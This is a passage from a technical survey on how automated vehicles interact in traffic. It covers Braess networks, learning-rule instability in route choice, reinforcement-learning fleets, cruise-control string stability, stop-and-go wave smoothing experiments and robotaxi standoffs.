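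The best-known example of a bad equilibrium is the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. Suppose 6,000 cars travel between the same two points by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes per 1,000 cars using it, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per 1,000 cars. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. With 3,000 cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

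The city now opens a link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. The link takes 10 minutes plus 2 minutes per 1,000 cars. The first driver to use it needs only 70 minutes, so others follow. At the new equilibrium, about 1,730 cars use the link and every trip takes 90.8 minutes, including trips that avoid the link. If the city doubles the link's capacity, so that the link takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute per 1,000 cars, every trip takes 92 minutes.

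This network comes from Mehr and Horowitz (2019), *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*. They point out that automated cars can drive closer together, which increases a road's capacity much as widening it would. They report that total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6, or nearly 3%, when 10% of the cars are automated and only the link gains capacity. However, recalculating from their parameters, with each road's travel time as a fixed part plus a part proportional to traffic, gives a rise of at most 0.4%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

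Mehr and Horowitz prove that, in their model, a larger share of automated cars can't increase total delay if all trips have the same start and destination and the cars raise every road's capacity by the same proportion. If the proportions differ, total delay can rise, and in one example it was higher with only automated cars than with none. It can also rise when the proportions are equal but trips have different starts and destinations. In their example of this, automated cars are used for only one of the trips, perhaps from a rich neighbourhood, and that trip becomes shorter while the others become longer. If the proportions are equal and travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, total delay can rise by at most a third.

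Adding a road or capacity to a Braess network can slow traffic even when forecasts don't flip, the flow is stable and every driver predicts travel times correctly.

### Vehicles that share their intended routes

A Wardrop equilibrium is a state in which traffic could settle, but it may never get there. Varga's online routing games describe cars that enter a network continuously, each choosing the route that looks best when it enters. He measures the value of live traffic data as the ratio of travel time with the data to travel time without it, so a ratio below 1 means the data helps.

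If each car selfishly picks its best route, traffic in the model may fluctuate rather than reach an equilibrium, and the result isn't guaranteed to stay below 1. Cars that enter later may find a faster route and catch up with cars that entered earlier, causing a jam where they meet. Varga calls this single flow intensification.

One improvement is for cars to share their planned routes. Each car sends its chosen route to a central service, which combines these routes with current traffic to forecast congestion. Cars that haven't chosen yet use this forecast to choose a route, then report it. Varga notes that navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze could in principle do this, since they have data on where their users intend to go.

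Sharing plans still doesn't guarantee that traffic reaches an equilibrium or that live data helps. The service's forecast can't include the choices of cars that are deciding at the same moment, and those choices may depend on each other. In the two-route example with 1,000 cars, 300 followers who decide together all see the same forecast and take the same route. If they decide in groups of ten, and each group takes the route with fewer cars so far, the routes never differ by more than ten cars, or 12 seconds.

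Varga reports a guarantee that cars are at most slightly worse off with the data than without it. The guarantee covers one small network with a single traffic flow, in which cars follow one another and so never decide at the same time. In 2017 he conjectured that preventing simultaneous decisions would also limit fluctuation in larger networks, but had not proved it. He also warned that a car might gain by reporting a false plan, and suggested that manufacturers certify that their software reports plans truthfully.

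These worst-case results show that sharing plans can fail in some networks, but not that it usually does. The guarantee for the small network suggests that the timing of decisions matters at least as much as the quality of the data.

### Learning rules that adapt too fast

Drivers can also learn from past travel times without any central forecast. A standard learning rule is the multiplicative weights update, which makes an option less likely the more it cost last time. In the two-route example, it becomes

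odds of taking A tomorrow = odds of taking A today × exp(−η × (A's time − B's time)).

The times are in minutes, and the learning rate η sets how strongly drivers react. If η is 0.1 and A was 4 minutes slower, the odds of taking A fall by about a third.

Suppose everyone uses this rule and 60% of drivers start on route A. With η at 0.1, they split almost exactly evenly the next day. With η at 0.3, the share on A goes from 60% to 31%, 81% and 9%, and eventually alternates between about 93% and 7%. The average trip then takes about 27 minutes instead of 20.

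Near the even split, the imbalance changes by a factor of 1 − 10η each day, so it shrinks if η is below 0.2. At that value, each minute of difference changes the odds by about 22%. If only a share s of the traffic uses the rule and the rest splits evenly, the factor is 1 − 10sη. With η at 0.3, traffic is stable until two-thirds of the cars use the rule. The same software could therefore work well in a small fleet but cause large swings once the fleet grows.

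Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, prove that such a threshold always exists in a general two-route model. They combine total demand and the learning rate in a single number *a*, and write *b* for the share of drivers on the first route at equilibrium. The daily change in that share is

new share = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*) exp(*a*(*x* − *b*))),

where *x* is the current share. Differentiating this at *x* = *b* shows that a small imbalance shrinks only if *a* is below 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is 8 when the equilibrium is an even split.

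At high demand, traffic alternates between two states if the equilibrium is an even split, as in the example. If the equilibrium is uneven, sufficiently high demand makes traffic chaotic in a technical sense. Cycles of every length exist, and there are infinitely many starting points for which the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. This makes traffic practically impossible to predict far ahead, even though the rule contains no randomness.

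Averaged over time, however, each route's share of traffic equals the equilibrium share. In the earlier example, a city that looked only at monthly averages would see an even split, although 93% of drivers crowd onto a single route on any given day.

The theorem assumes that a large population of drivers update at the same moment, with a fixed learning rate, and that each driver knows the travel time on both routes, including the one they didn't take. Chotibut and colleagues extend it to more routes, travel times that rise more steeply with traffic, and drivers who differ from one another. Gradually lowering the learning rate may not prevent instability if demand grows at the same time.

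Route choices can oscillate with only two agents. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two agents that repeatedly choose between two identical routes. An agent's delay is 0.5 if it has the route to itself and 1 if it shares it. Both agents start with the same probability of taking the first route, and the learning rate is high enough that each unit of delay divides a route's weight by about 22,000. From almost any starting probability, both agents end up alternating in step between about a 14% and an 86% chance of taking the first route. When one route's delay is 40% greater than the other's and the learning rate is even higher, the agents' choices can become chaotic.

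They trace this to simultaneous best responses, which also caused the flipping in the earlier speed model. A small change to the rule prevents it. The version above multiplies an option's weight by (1 − ε)^cost, where ε is the learning rate, while a linear version multiplies it by 1 − ε × cost. If both agents start at 60% with the same very high ε, the original version moves them to about 36% and the linear version moves them to almost exactly 50%.

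Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version converges in every congestion game, a game in which the cost of each option depends on how many agents use it. It converges for any number of agents, even with different learning rates, as long as the multiplier stays positive. They show that a measure of expected congestion falls at every step until the process reaches a fixed point. That point is a Nash equilibrium if the fixed points are isolated and each agent starts with some chance of taking every option.

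The learning rates in the two-agent examples are far higher than a sensible designer would choose. Ordinary commuters also don't all reconsider their routes at the same moment using the same formula. A company that updates its whole fleet overnight would come closer to these assumptions, but it could easily avoid the problem by rerouting only some of its cars.

### Fleets that learn routes among human drivers

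A research group that includes Rafał Kucharski at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków has studied route choice in SUMO, a simulator that models each vehicle's movement. In the group's experiments, simulated humans repeat the same trip every day until their route choices settle. Some of them then switch to automated cars, which choose routes using reinforcement learning and are usually rewarded for shorter travel times.

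Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way to those on the longer one, so delays occur when drivers use both routes. In each of the two equilibria, all the drivers take the same route. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds in one equilibrium and 65.9 seconds in the other.

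A single automated car quickly learned the right route with every method tested. When ten cars learned at once, only two of the seven methods settled on a good solution within 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years). Those two, IPPO and MAPPO, are multi-vehicle versions of a standard learning method. Some methods began to fail with as few as three to five automated cars.

The table shows average travel times in seconds after training that started from the better equilibrium. In the last column, human drivers also changed routes with a probability of 10%.

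| Learning method | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone | Everyone, if humans adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (humans only) | – | 53.1 | 53.1 | – |
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| Five other methods | 67.9–72.1 | 66.2–71.5 | 67.0–71.8 | 65.6–72.2 |

When humans adapted, IPPO and MAPPO still settled, but the system moved towards the worse equilibrium. Average travel times in this case were shorter with some of the methods that had failed to settle, so stable route choices don't necessarily keep travel times short.

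When traffic started from the worse equilibrium and human drivers did not adapt, failed learning mostly slowed the automated cars. Their trips averaged 69.9 seconds with the two successful methods and between 77.5 and 84.2 seconds with the others, while the human drivers became slightly faster.

Central control gave mixed results. It made the average trip much longer when the experiment began in the better equilibrium. In one case that began in the worse equilibrium, the reported average trip time was 39.5 seconds, well below the supposed optimum. That figure may be an error or reflect a different set-up.

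Psarou and colleagues argue that such training could disrupt real cities, because existing simulators don't reproduce human route choice well enough, so the cars would have to learn on real streets. But a company is unlikely to let its fleet take nearly random routes for years when ordinary navigation software is available. The experiment is stronger evidence that standard learning methods work poorly when several cars learn at once than it is that fleets will cause this disruption.

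The effects seem milder in larger simulations. *RouteRL* (2025) introduces the group's software and demonstrates it on networks in Cologne, Ingolstadt and Manhattan. In the Cologne simulation, automated cars replaced 40 of 100 human drivers and arrived earlier on average than the remaining humans under every behaviour tested. The paper reports that introducing automated cars can increase human travel times. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) uses a similar design, with human drivers who minimise their own delays.

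Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France, with four possible routes for each trip. Human drivers learned for 300 days. Automated cars then replaced a share of them and trained for 10,000 days before a 100-day test.

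In Ingolstadt, when 40% of cars were automated and minimised only their own travel times, those cars became 3.74% faster than before the switch and human drivers became 1.66% slower. The average for all vehicles improved by 0.50%.

Psarou and colleagues then added a social penalty to the reward:

reward = −own travel time − β × delay caused to others.

The delay a car causes was measured by running the same day again without the car and comparing everyone else's travel times. Suppose a route saves a car 60 seconds but delays others by 300 seconds in total, while the alternative causes no delay. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 30 seconds (0.1 × 300), and the car still gains by taking the faster route. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 150 seconds, and the car should take the alternative.

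With β at 0.1, human drivers were only 1.06% slower than before the switch, automated cars were 3.79% faster, and the average improved by 0.88%. Psarou and colleagues conclude that automated cars benefit from being considerate. However, the cars' gain rose by only 0.05 percentage points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.7 points across the three repetitions. The evidence that human drivers benefit is more convincing.

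Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 points and reduced the automated cars' gain by 1.3 points. Raising it to 0.5 also made overall travel times worse. One possible reason is that the penalty adds up small changes in many vehicles' travel times, and the total may be too noisy for a car to learn from.

Considerate cars can also do worse than selfish ones. When only the 10% of automated cars with the most influence on traffic received the social penalty, they became 0.18% slower than before the switch, while the other automated cars became 4.21% faster. A company would therefore have an incentive to let other companies' cars receive the penalty instead of its own.

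These city simulations can't show whether humans and automated cars would keep adapting to each other, because the humans stopped learning when the automated cars arrived and the automated cars stopped learning before the test. They do show who gains and loses under the learned routes.

Fleets might also vary their routes deliberately. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) models drivers who can switch between choosing their own routes and letting a fleet operator choose. The operator can often win all the customers by copying the routes they would have chosen themselves. But when drivers have different preferences, the operator may do better by heavily randomising their routes, which could make travel conditions unpredictable from day to day. "Chaos" here means this unpredictability, not the mathematical chaos described earlier.

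The concern is about future fleets. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) says that connected automated vehicles still have too small a market share to influence urban routing significantly, even in Los Angeles and Beijing.

### When altruistic routing helps

Yi and Wei study automated cars that choose routes only to minimise total travel time. Each car evaluates a road by adding its own travel time to the delay it causes everyone else there. If the travel time is *t*(*f*) with traffic *f*, this sum is *t*(*f*) + *f* × *t*′(*f*), where *t*′(*f*) is the increase in travel time per unit of added traffic.

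Suppose route A again takes 10 + 20x minutes, but route B always takes 30. If everyone is selfish, they all take A and spend 30 minutes. If 30% are altruists, they take B, because each extra car on A adds 10 + 40x minutes to all drivers' total travel time, which is 38 minutes even with only the selfish drivers on A. The selfish drivers now take 24 minutes, and the average falls to 25.8. The altruists still take 30 minutes.

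Whether altruists reduce total travel time depends on the network. Yi and Wei derive these conditions for travel times that rise with a power of the traffic, which includes a formula that traffic engineers commonly use:

- **Total time cannot rise** if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the automated cars arrived. This is always possible when the network is a chain of junctions with parallel roads between each one and the next.
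- **Total time stays the same** if all routes take equally long when empty. This applies to the original two-route example, where an even split is already optimal.
- **Total time rises**, at least while altruists are rare, if the time they give up exceeds what the other drivers save. The proof of this condition requires linear travel times and some further assumptions about the routes in use.

The paper illustrates the last condition with a Braess network that has an additional direct road. In the first version, total travel time falls overall as the share of altruists grows. With a different direct road, total travel time rises until altruists make up about 5% of the traffic.

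Their parameters show why. Before any altruists arrive, an ordinary trip takes about 13.9 time units and the unused direct road takes 18.3. An altruist who moves to the direct road therefore travels 4.4 units longer. If the other drivers kept to their routes, they would save at least 4.9 units in total. But some switch to the roads the altruist has left, which reduces the saving to slightly less than 4.4 units. The altruist makes the same mistake as a planner that ignores how others will react to its move. The harm in this example is tiny, since total travel time rises by less than 0.1% at its peak.

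Central control might not fix this. Yi and Wei prove that if travel times are convex, meaning that each additional car adds at least as much delay as the one before, a controller that routes all the altruistic cars reaches the same equilibria as cars that choose independently. But their controller takes the human drivers' routes as given, so one that predicted how people would respond might do better.

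## Road experiments with vehicles that follow each other

Drivers in a motorway lane mostly react to the car in front and don't have to settle who goes first, but a small change of speed can still grow as it passes backwards through the traffic. Researchers have produced this instability with real cars, whereas the clashes at junctions and the swings in route choice described so far come from models and simulations.

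### What makes a small dip grow

String stability depends on whether each car amplifies or reduces the speed change of the car ahead. If each car multiplies the change by 1.1, a 1 m/s dip in speed at the front of a line grows to 6.7 m/s after 20 cars, because 1.1²⁰ is about 6.7. If each car multiplies it by 0.95, the same dip shrinks to 0.36 m/s.

A sluggish response can push the factor above 1. Suppose the leader slows from 25 to 23 m/s, and the follower takes a second to detect this and then brakes gently. The follower is faster during that time, so the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, the follower has to drop below 23 m/s for a while, so the next car has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

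Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe a following car with this model:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − *s*₀ − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

Here *s*₀ is the gap the car would leave at a standstill, and *T* is the time gap, the extra following distance in seconds of driving. The gains *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The car's data on the gap and the leader's speed are delayed by τ.

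Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls in a regular wave with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed then rises and falls at the same frequency. Without any delay, the ratio between the sizes of the two swings follows from

factor² = (*k*₁² + *k*₂²ω²) / ((*k*₁ − ω²)² + (*k*₁*T* + *k*₂)²ω²).

This never exceeds 1, whatever the frequency, if *k*₁*T*²/2 + *k*₂*T* is at least 1. The same calculation with a delay gives the condition

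*T*(*k*₁*T*/2 + *k*₂) − τ(*k*₁*T* + *k*₂) ≥ 1.

A longer time gap *T* normally makes the condition easier to meet, and a longer delay τ makes it harder. Raising the gain *k*₂ helps only if *T* is longer than τ, and raising the gain *k*₁ helps only if *T* is more than twice τ. A car that keeps a fixed distance at every speed has a *T* of zero and can never meet the condition.

For example, Gunter and colleagues describe a car with both gains at 0.2, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a delay of 0.1 seconds. The left side is 0.475, so a line of such cars is unstable. Raising *k*₂ to 0.6 increases the left side to 1.035, which is just enough for stability. If the delay then doubles to 0.2 seconds, the left side falls to 0.945 and the line is unstable again. With *k*₂ still at 0.6 and a time gap of 2 seconds, the line would remain stable with a delay of up to 0.6 seconds.

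### Production cars on adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a gap to the car in front, while the driver still steers. Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, all widely sold in the United States, over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car changed its speed in set patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph or slowing for five seconds, while the test car followed on cruise control. The researchers recorded both cars with GPS and looked for the gains, time gap and delay that best reproduced the follower's speed.

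All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and their longest following distance. The fitted time gaps ranged from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds and the delays from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

Putting the fitted values into the condition above gives values between −0.14 and 0.28 for the 14 combinations of model and setting, far below the 1 required for stability. Several fitted delays were just under 1 second, the maximum the fitting procedure allowed, so the real delays may have been longer. But even with no delay, the best combination would reach only 0.45, because the gains were too weak for the time gaps. Manufacturers may have chosen gentle responses for comfort, although the tests can't confirm that.

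Gunter and colleagues then tested the prediction on the road. A computer-controlled lead car travelled at 80 km/h, followed by seven identical cars on cruise control at their shortest following distance. The lead car slowed quickly to 71 km/h. Each following car braked harder than the one in front of it, and the last fell below 40 km/h, the lowest speed at which its cruise control worked, so its driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew from about 10 km/h for the lead car to 40 km/h for the last, an increase of about 23% per car.

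The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to just under 54 km/h. In simulations of the other car models, one cruise control switched itself off in any line longer than four cars, while a hybrid's stayed on in lines of up to 15. Some simulated cars collided, but the simulations left out the emergency braking that real cars have.

The factor also depends on how quickly the leader's speed changes. With the fitted values for the model used in the eight-car test, each car multiplies a swing that repeats every 35 seconds by about 1.28, but shrinks a 10-second swing to 0.53 of its size. At the longest following distance, the largest factor is about 1.16. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reports an apparently milder finding, that a 2015 electric car's cruise control was string unstable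 but lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances. The factor's dependence on how quickly speed changes may explain this.

Human drivers also amplify disturbances, so unstable cruise control could still be an improvement on them. Gunter and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test human drivers on the same course. They tested 2018 models, and manufacturers may have changed their software since.

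These tests provide good evidence that automated speed control can amplify a disturbance, but little evidence about mutual prediction. Ordinary cruise control responds to the gap and speed it has measured, without estimating what the leader will do next. Cars in a lane also mostly affect the cars behind them. If the second car brakes, the third must respond, but the first can drive on as before. At a crossing, each of two cars can act in a way that makes the other's prediction wrong.

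### One controlled car on a ring

This changes when the cars drive in a circle, because the effects of each car's response eventually reach that car again. Sugiyama and colleagues showed that about 20 people driving around a circle will produce a stop-and-go wave without any bottleneck or lane change. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment on a 260-metre circle and let a computer control the speed of one car.

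The other 20 or 21 drivers were told to drive as they would in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared in all three experiments, after 55 to 161 seconds.

In the first experiment, an outside observer chose a speed for the controlled car, which held that speed as long as it was safe. The safe distance depended on how fast the car was closing in on its leader. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, for example, the controller began to slow the car when the gap fell below 15 metres. At 9.75 metres it matched the leader's speed, and at 7.5 metres it commanded a stop. The researchers changed the chosen speed several times during the run.

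| Controlled car | Spread of all cars' speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Flow (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control, wave present | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
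| 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Human control again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

The chosen speed works as a forecast of the average speed that the traffic can sustain. When the forecast is about right, the controlled car lets a gap open while its leader speeds away, then closes the gap while the leader brakes, so it hardly has to brake itself. At 8.0 m/s the forecast was too high, so the car kept catching up with its leader and slowing down, and the wave came back. Raising the chosen speed by 0.5 m/s reduced the flow by about 6%.

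In the second experiment, a trained driver controlled the car by hand and cut the spread of speeds by about half, so smoothing the wave didn't require a computer. In the third, the car's target speed was its own average over the past 38 seconds, roughly one lap, so no outside observer was needed. The spread of speeds fell by 55%, but the traffic flow also fell slightly.

The largest improvements come from the best period of each run, so they somewhat overstate the controller's typical effect. The effect on flow is less clear than the effect on the wave. In the first run, flow was highest after the researchers switched the controller off, perhaps because the drivers had got better at driving in a circle. But the wave grew back both when the forecast was too high and when a human took over again, which is strong evidence that the controlled car had suppressed it.

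### One hundred cars on a motorway

The CIRCLES consortium of American universities tested this idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a four-lane motorway with regular stop-and-go traffic and more than 150,000 vehicles a day. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, the test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. It used 100 cars with modified cruise control, and people steered them.

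*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a two-layer system. A central speed planner combined traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A controller in each car used the car's own sensors to adjust the speed. The teams tried several kinds of controller, including neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

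*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how these networks were trained. In simulation, the lead car replayed a recorded drive on the same motorway. A controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The lead car therefore never reacted to the controlled car, and the network learned only to reduce the speed changes that the controlled car passed on to the cars behind.

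The most detailed published measurement comes from a single car with a hand-designed controller. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tracked the car and its neighbours with roadside cameras during a morning rush hour. As a traffic wave passed through, the variance in speed was 19.6 m²/s² among cars in the 1,400 metres ahead of it and 9.4 m²/s² among those in the 400 metres behind, a reduction of 52%, though the benefit faded further back.

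| Distance behind the controlled car | Speed variance compared with the 1,400 metres ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The paper's introduction claims a reduction of 50% over 1.4 km, but these figures support that claim only up to about 600 metres. At 20 metres per car, 600 metres of one lane holds about 30 cars, so each lane would need roughly one controlled car in 30 to keep the wave reduced. That is near the upper end of the 1–3% share the researchers expected in the test.

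The effect was also much weaker on the motorway than on the ring, where the best period reduced the standard deviation by 81%, equivalent to a 96% reduction in variance. The difference makes sense because the same wave returns to the controlled car every lap on the ring, while on a motorway the car meets each wave only once and the human drivers behind it can start a new one.

The comparison uses one wave in one lane, and uses the traffic ahead to estimate what would have happened without the controller. The wave passed through the whole stretch two lanes away at the same time and place, which supports Hayat and colleagues' interpretation. However, the controller sometimes switched itself off after hard braking or when another car cut in. If traffic was moving too slowly for it to restart, the driver followed its speed commands manually while a passenger watched the screen.

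Evidence for the effect of all 100 cars is weaker. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) says that the Berkeley researchers reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use. BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley group, puts the energy savings at 15–20% for traffic near the controlled cars. The saving for the whole motorway would presumably be smaller.

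### Forecasting the leader's next move

The simplest way to anticipate a leader is to assume that it will go on braking or accelerating at its present rate. In the model above, this adds a term *k*₃ × leader's acceleration. If *k*₃ is no more than 1 and the acceleration data have the same delay as the other measurements, the condition for stability becomes

*T*(*k*₁*T*/2 + *k*₂) − τ(*k*₁*T* + *k*₂) ≥ 1 − *k*₃.

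Gunter and colleagues model ordinary cruise control with a *k*₃ of zero. With a *k*₃ of 1, the follower matches the leader's braking as soon as it detects it, so it loses much less of the gap and has less to recover. In theory, this would stabilise 12 of the 14 combinations they tested. The other two are short settings at which the fitted delay is longer than the time gap, so even a full response comes too late.

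If *k*₃ is above 1, very quick disturbances grow by a factor of about *k*₃ per car, although a real car's engine and brakes would weaken the quickest ones. This can happen when a car forecasts too far ahead. If a car responds to the speed its leader would have in *H* seconds at constant acceleration, and otherwise follows the same rule, *k*₃ equals *k*₂ × *H*. For the first manufacturer's compact SUV at its longest following distance, *k*₂ was 0.221, and the line would be stable only if *H* were between about 3.6 and 4.5 seconds. A shorter forecast wouldn't make up for the weak gains and the delay, and a longer one would cause overreaction.

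A leader that brakes at 1 m/s² for one second slows by 1 m/s. A five-second forecast that assumes constant braking predicts a drop of 5 m/s, and a follower that acts on it will brake too hard. The same forecasting method is much more accurate in a wave that builds up over half a minute. Anticipation therefore works best for the slow swings in speed that the 2018 cars amplified most, and is riskiest when the leader brakes briefly or the measurements are noisy.

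Overreaction would matter more if many cars in a row made such forecasts. If the second car brakes too hard, the third car extrapolates from that braking and brakes even harder. If each car amplified the disturbance by a factor of 1.2, it would grow about sixfold over ten cars. The road experiments above don't test this, because the cars in the cruise-control platoons made no forecasts and each Nashville car was expected to have 30 to 100 human-driven cars around it.

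### A pessimistic forecast with a mild response

Hayat and colleagues' controller makes the even more extreme assumption that a braking leader will keep braking at the same rate until it stops. But it responds with the gentlest constant braking that would avoid a collision in that case.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the follower has 20 metres to spare beyond its safety distance. The leader starts braking at 2 m/s², which would bring it to a stop after 100 metres. The follower then has 120 metres to stop, so it needs to brake at only 20²/(2 × 120) = 1.67 m/s². If the leader releases the brakes after a second or two, the follower has slowed by less than the leader, so the disturbance has shrunk.

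The controller also calculates a second limit on acceleration, which assumes the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and a third based on the target speed. It always uses the lowest of the three, so a target speed that is too high can't override the crash protection. This is much like the contingency planning described at the start.

Wang (2025), in *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection*, gets a similar effect without forecasting a full stop. The controlled car follows a softened version of its leader's speed changes. In simulated lines of ten vehicles, this reduced oscillations by up to 47% and fuel use by up to 2.7%, and the smoothing was stronger when more vehicles were automated.

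### Missing and outdated data

Forecasts can also go wrong when data are missing. In the Nashville test, the car's front sensor lost track of the leader several times, which can happen on a bend or a slope. The controller used the leader's average speed to estimate how fast the traffic would flow without the wave. If it replaced the missing data with the leader's last measured distance and speed, losing the leader during a slow moment would make it count that low speed repeatedly, which would lower the estimate.

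The car would then drive too slowly and drop further behind, perhaps so far that the radar couldn't detect the leader again. Hayat and colleagues call this a self-perpetuating situation. They solved it by gradually increasing the assumed gap while the signal was missing, so that the car sped up until it found its leader. The loop resembles the simulated deadlocks in which slow cars made each other's forecasts more cautious, although here only one vehicle was forecasting.

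The central speed planner, by contrast, had data from far ahead, but the data were old. Jang and colleagues report that its traffic feed was about three minutes out of date and gave one average speed, across all lanes, for each 500 to 800 metres of road. A wave travelling backwards at 15 km/h moves 750 metres in three minutes, so the feed might place it in the wrong segment. Hayat and colleagues limited the effect of these errors by keeping the planner's target speed within a set range of the leader's measured speed while the sensor could detect the leader.

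Fresher information from further ahead seems to help cars drive more smoothly and use less fuel. A U.S. Department of Transportation summary describes an analysis in which a connected car received information about traffic conditions 300, 550 or 850 metres ahead. The car absorbed the stop wave in every scenario and reduced fuel use by 14–18%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the first 300 metres. Argonne National Laboratory's *V2I Energy Savings on Track* reports that automated cars drove more smoothly when roadside equipment gave them a longer preview, and used up to 25% less fuel than human-driven cars. Neither finding directly shows whether a line of such cars would be string stable.

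Missing information about the traffic ahead can leave part of a wave in place without making the wave larger. *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020) simulates a motorway on which connected cars report the traffic around them and some of them slow down to dissolve waves. With an average of half a kilometre between connected cars, a controller with complete information removed nearly 80% of the delay, and one that relied on reports from all the connected cars removed about 72%. In one simulation, the first four connected cars to reach a wave sent no data, so the controller underestimated the wave's width, and the car it sent to absorb the wave removed only part of it.

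## Incidents in robotaxi fleets

Robotaxis drive in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel, whereas the cars in the motorway tests carried people who could take over. In cities such as San Francisco, several robotaxis are often on the same street. Most of the incidents below involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, partly because Waymo has so many cars on the road.

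These incidents look much alike to a bystander, who sees several driverless cars standing still and a queue forming behind them. Their causes differ a great deal, and in most cases nobody outside the company knows them.

### Standoffs on video

A 21-second video described by Miami New Times in 2026 shows two Waymos stopped at an intersection in Miami Beach while traffic builds up behind one of them. The person filming said both were trying to turn. Seconds later, one turned right. The newspaper could not establish when the standoff happened, and Waymo did not immediately respond to its questions.

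The two cars may have been waiting for each other. If the second car wanted to turn left into the same street, each would have waited as long as it predicted that the other might go. The video also fits other explanations. One car may have been waiting for a pedestrian outside the picture, or for an answer from Waymo's remote staff, while the second car waited for the first. The wait-for graph would then be a chain with no cycle, so the cars would not have been in a deadlock.

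A video can show that both cars stopped and stayed still for at least as long as it lasts. To find the cause, an engineer would need each car's internal records, which would show what it predicted, which plans it rejected and whether it requested help. The engineer could then replay the scene twice in simulation, removing a different car each time. If the remaining car drives on in both replays, the two were waiting for each other, but if it stays stopped in either one, something else was stopping it.

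A better-known video shows three Waymos blocking a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. Waymo confirmed that two empty cars touched at low speed during a multi-point turn (Zhou, 2025, *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). The third, coming from the other direction, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them (KGO-TV, 2025, *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*). Waymo's roadside team eventually drove the cars back to the depot manually.

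Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that automated cars may hesitate when several of them meet, because they follow rigid rules and lack the eye contact and body language that people use to settle such moments. This is a reasonable explanation of how the cars might have got into trouble, but a less convincing one for the long standstill, because the video begins after the contact. MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood* guesses instead that one car would have had to reverse illegally up a one-way road, or that Waymos wait for an employee whenever two vehicles touch. If the second guess is right, the cars stood still because of a rule about crashes, not because of their forecasts of each other.

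Zhou also describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos are stuck behind a delivery van. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, has stopped, and a fourth is stuck behind it. This looks closely similar to the narrow street in Varga's example. The queue makes it worse, since the third car can't back out while the fourth is behind it. Again, the video doesn't show what the cars were waiting for.

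In November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab robotaxi got stuck between two Waymos in Austin, Texas. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on the photos and account of Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. According to Dowling, one Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and ended up facing the Cybercab, while another came up behind.

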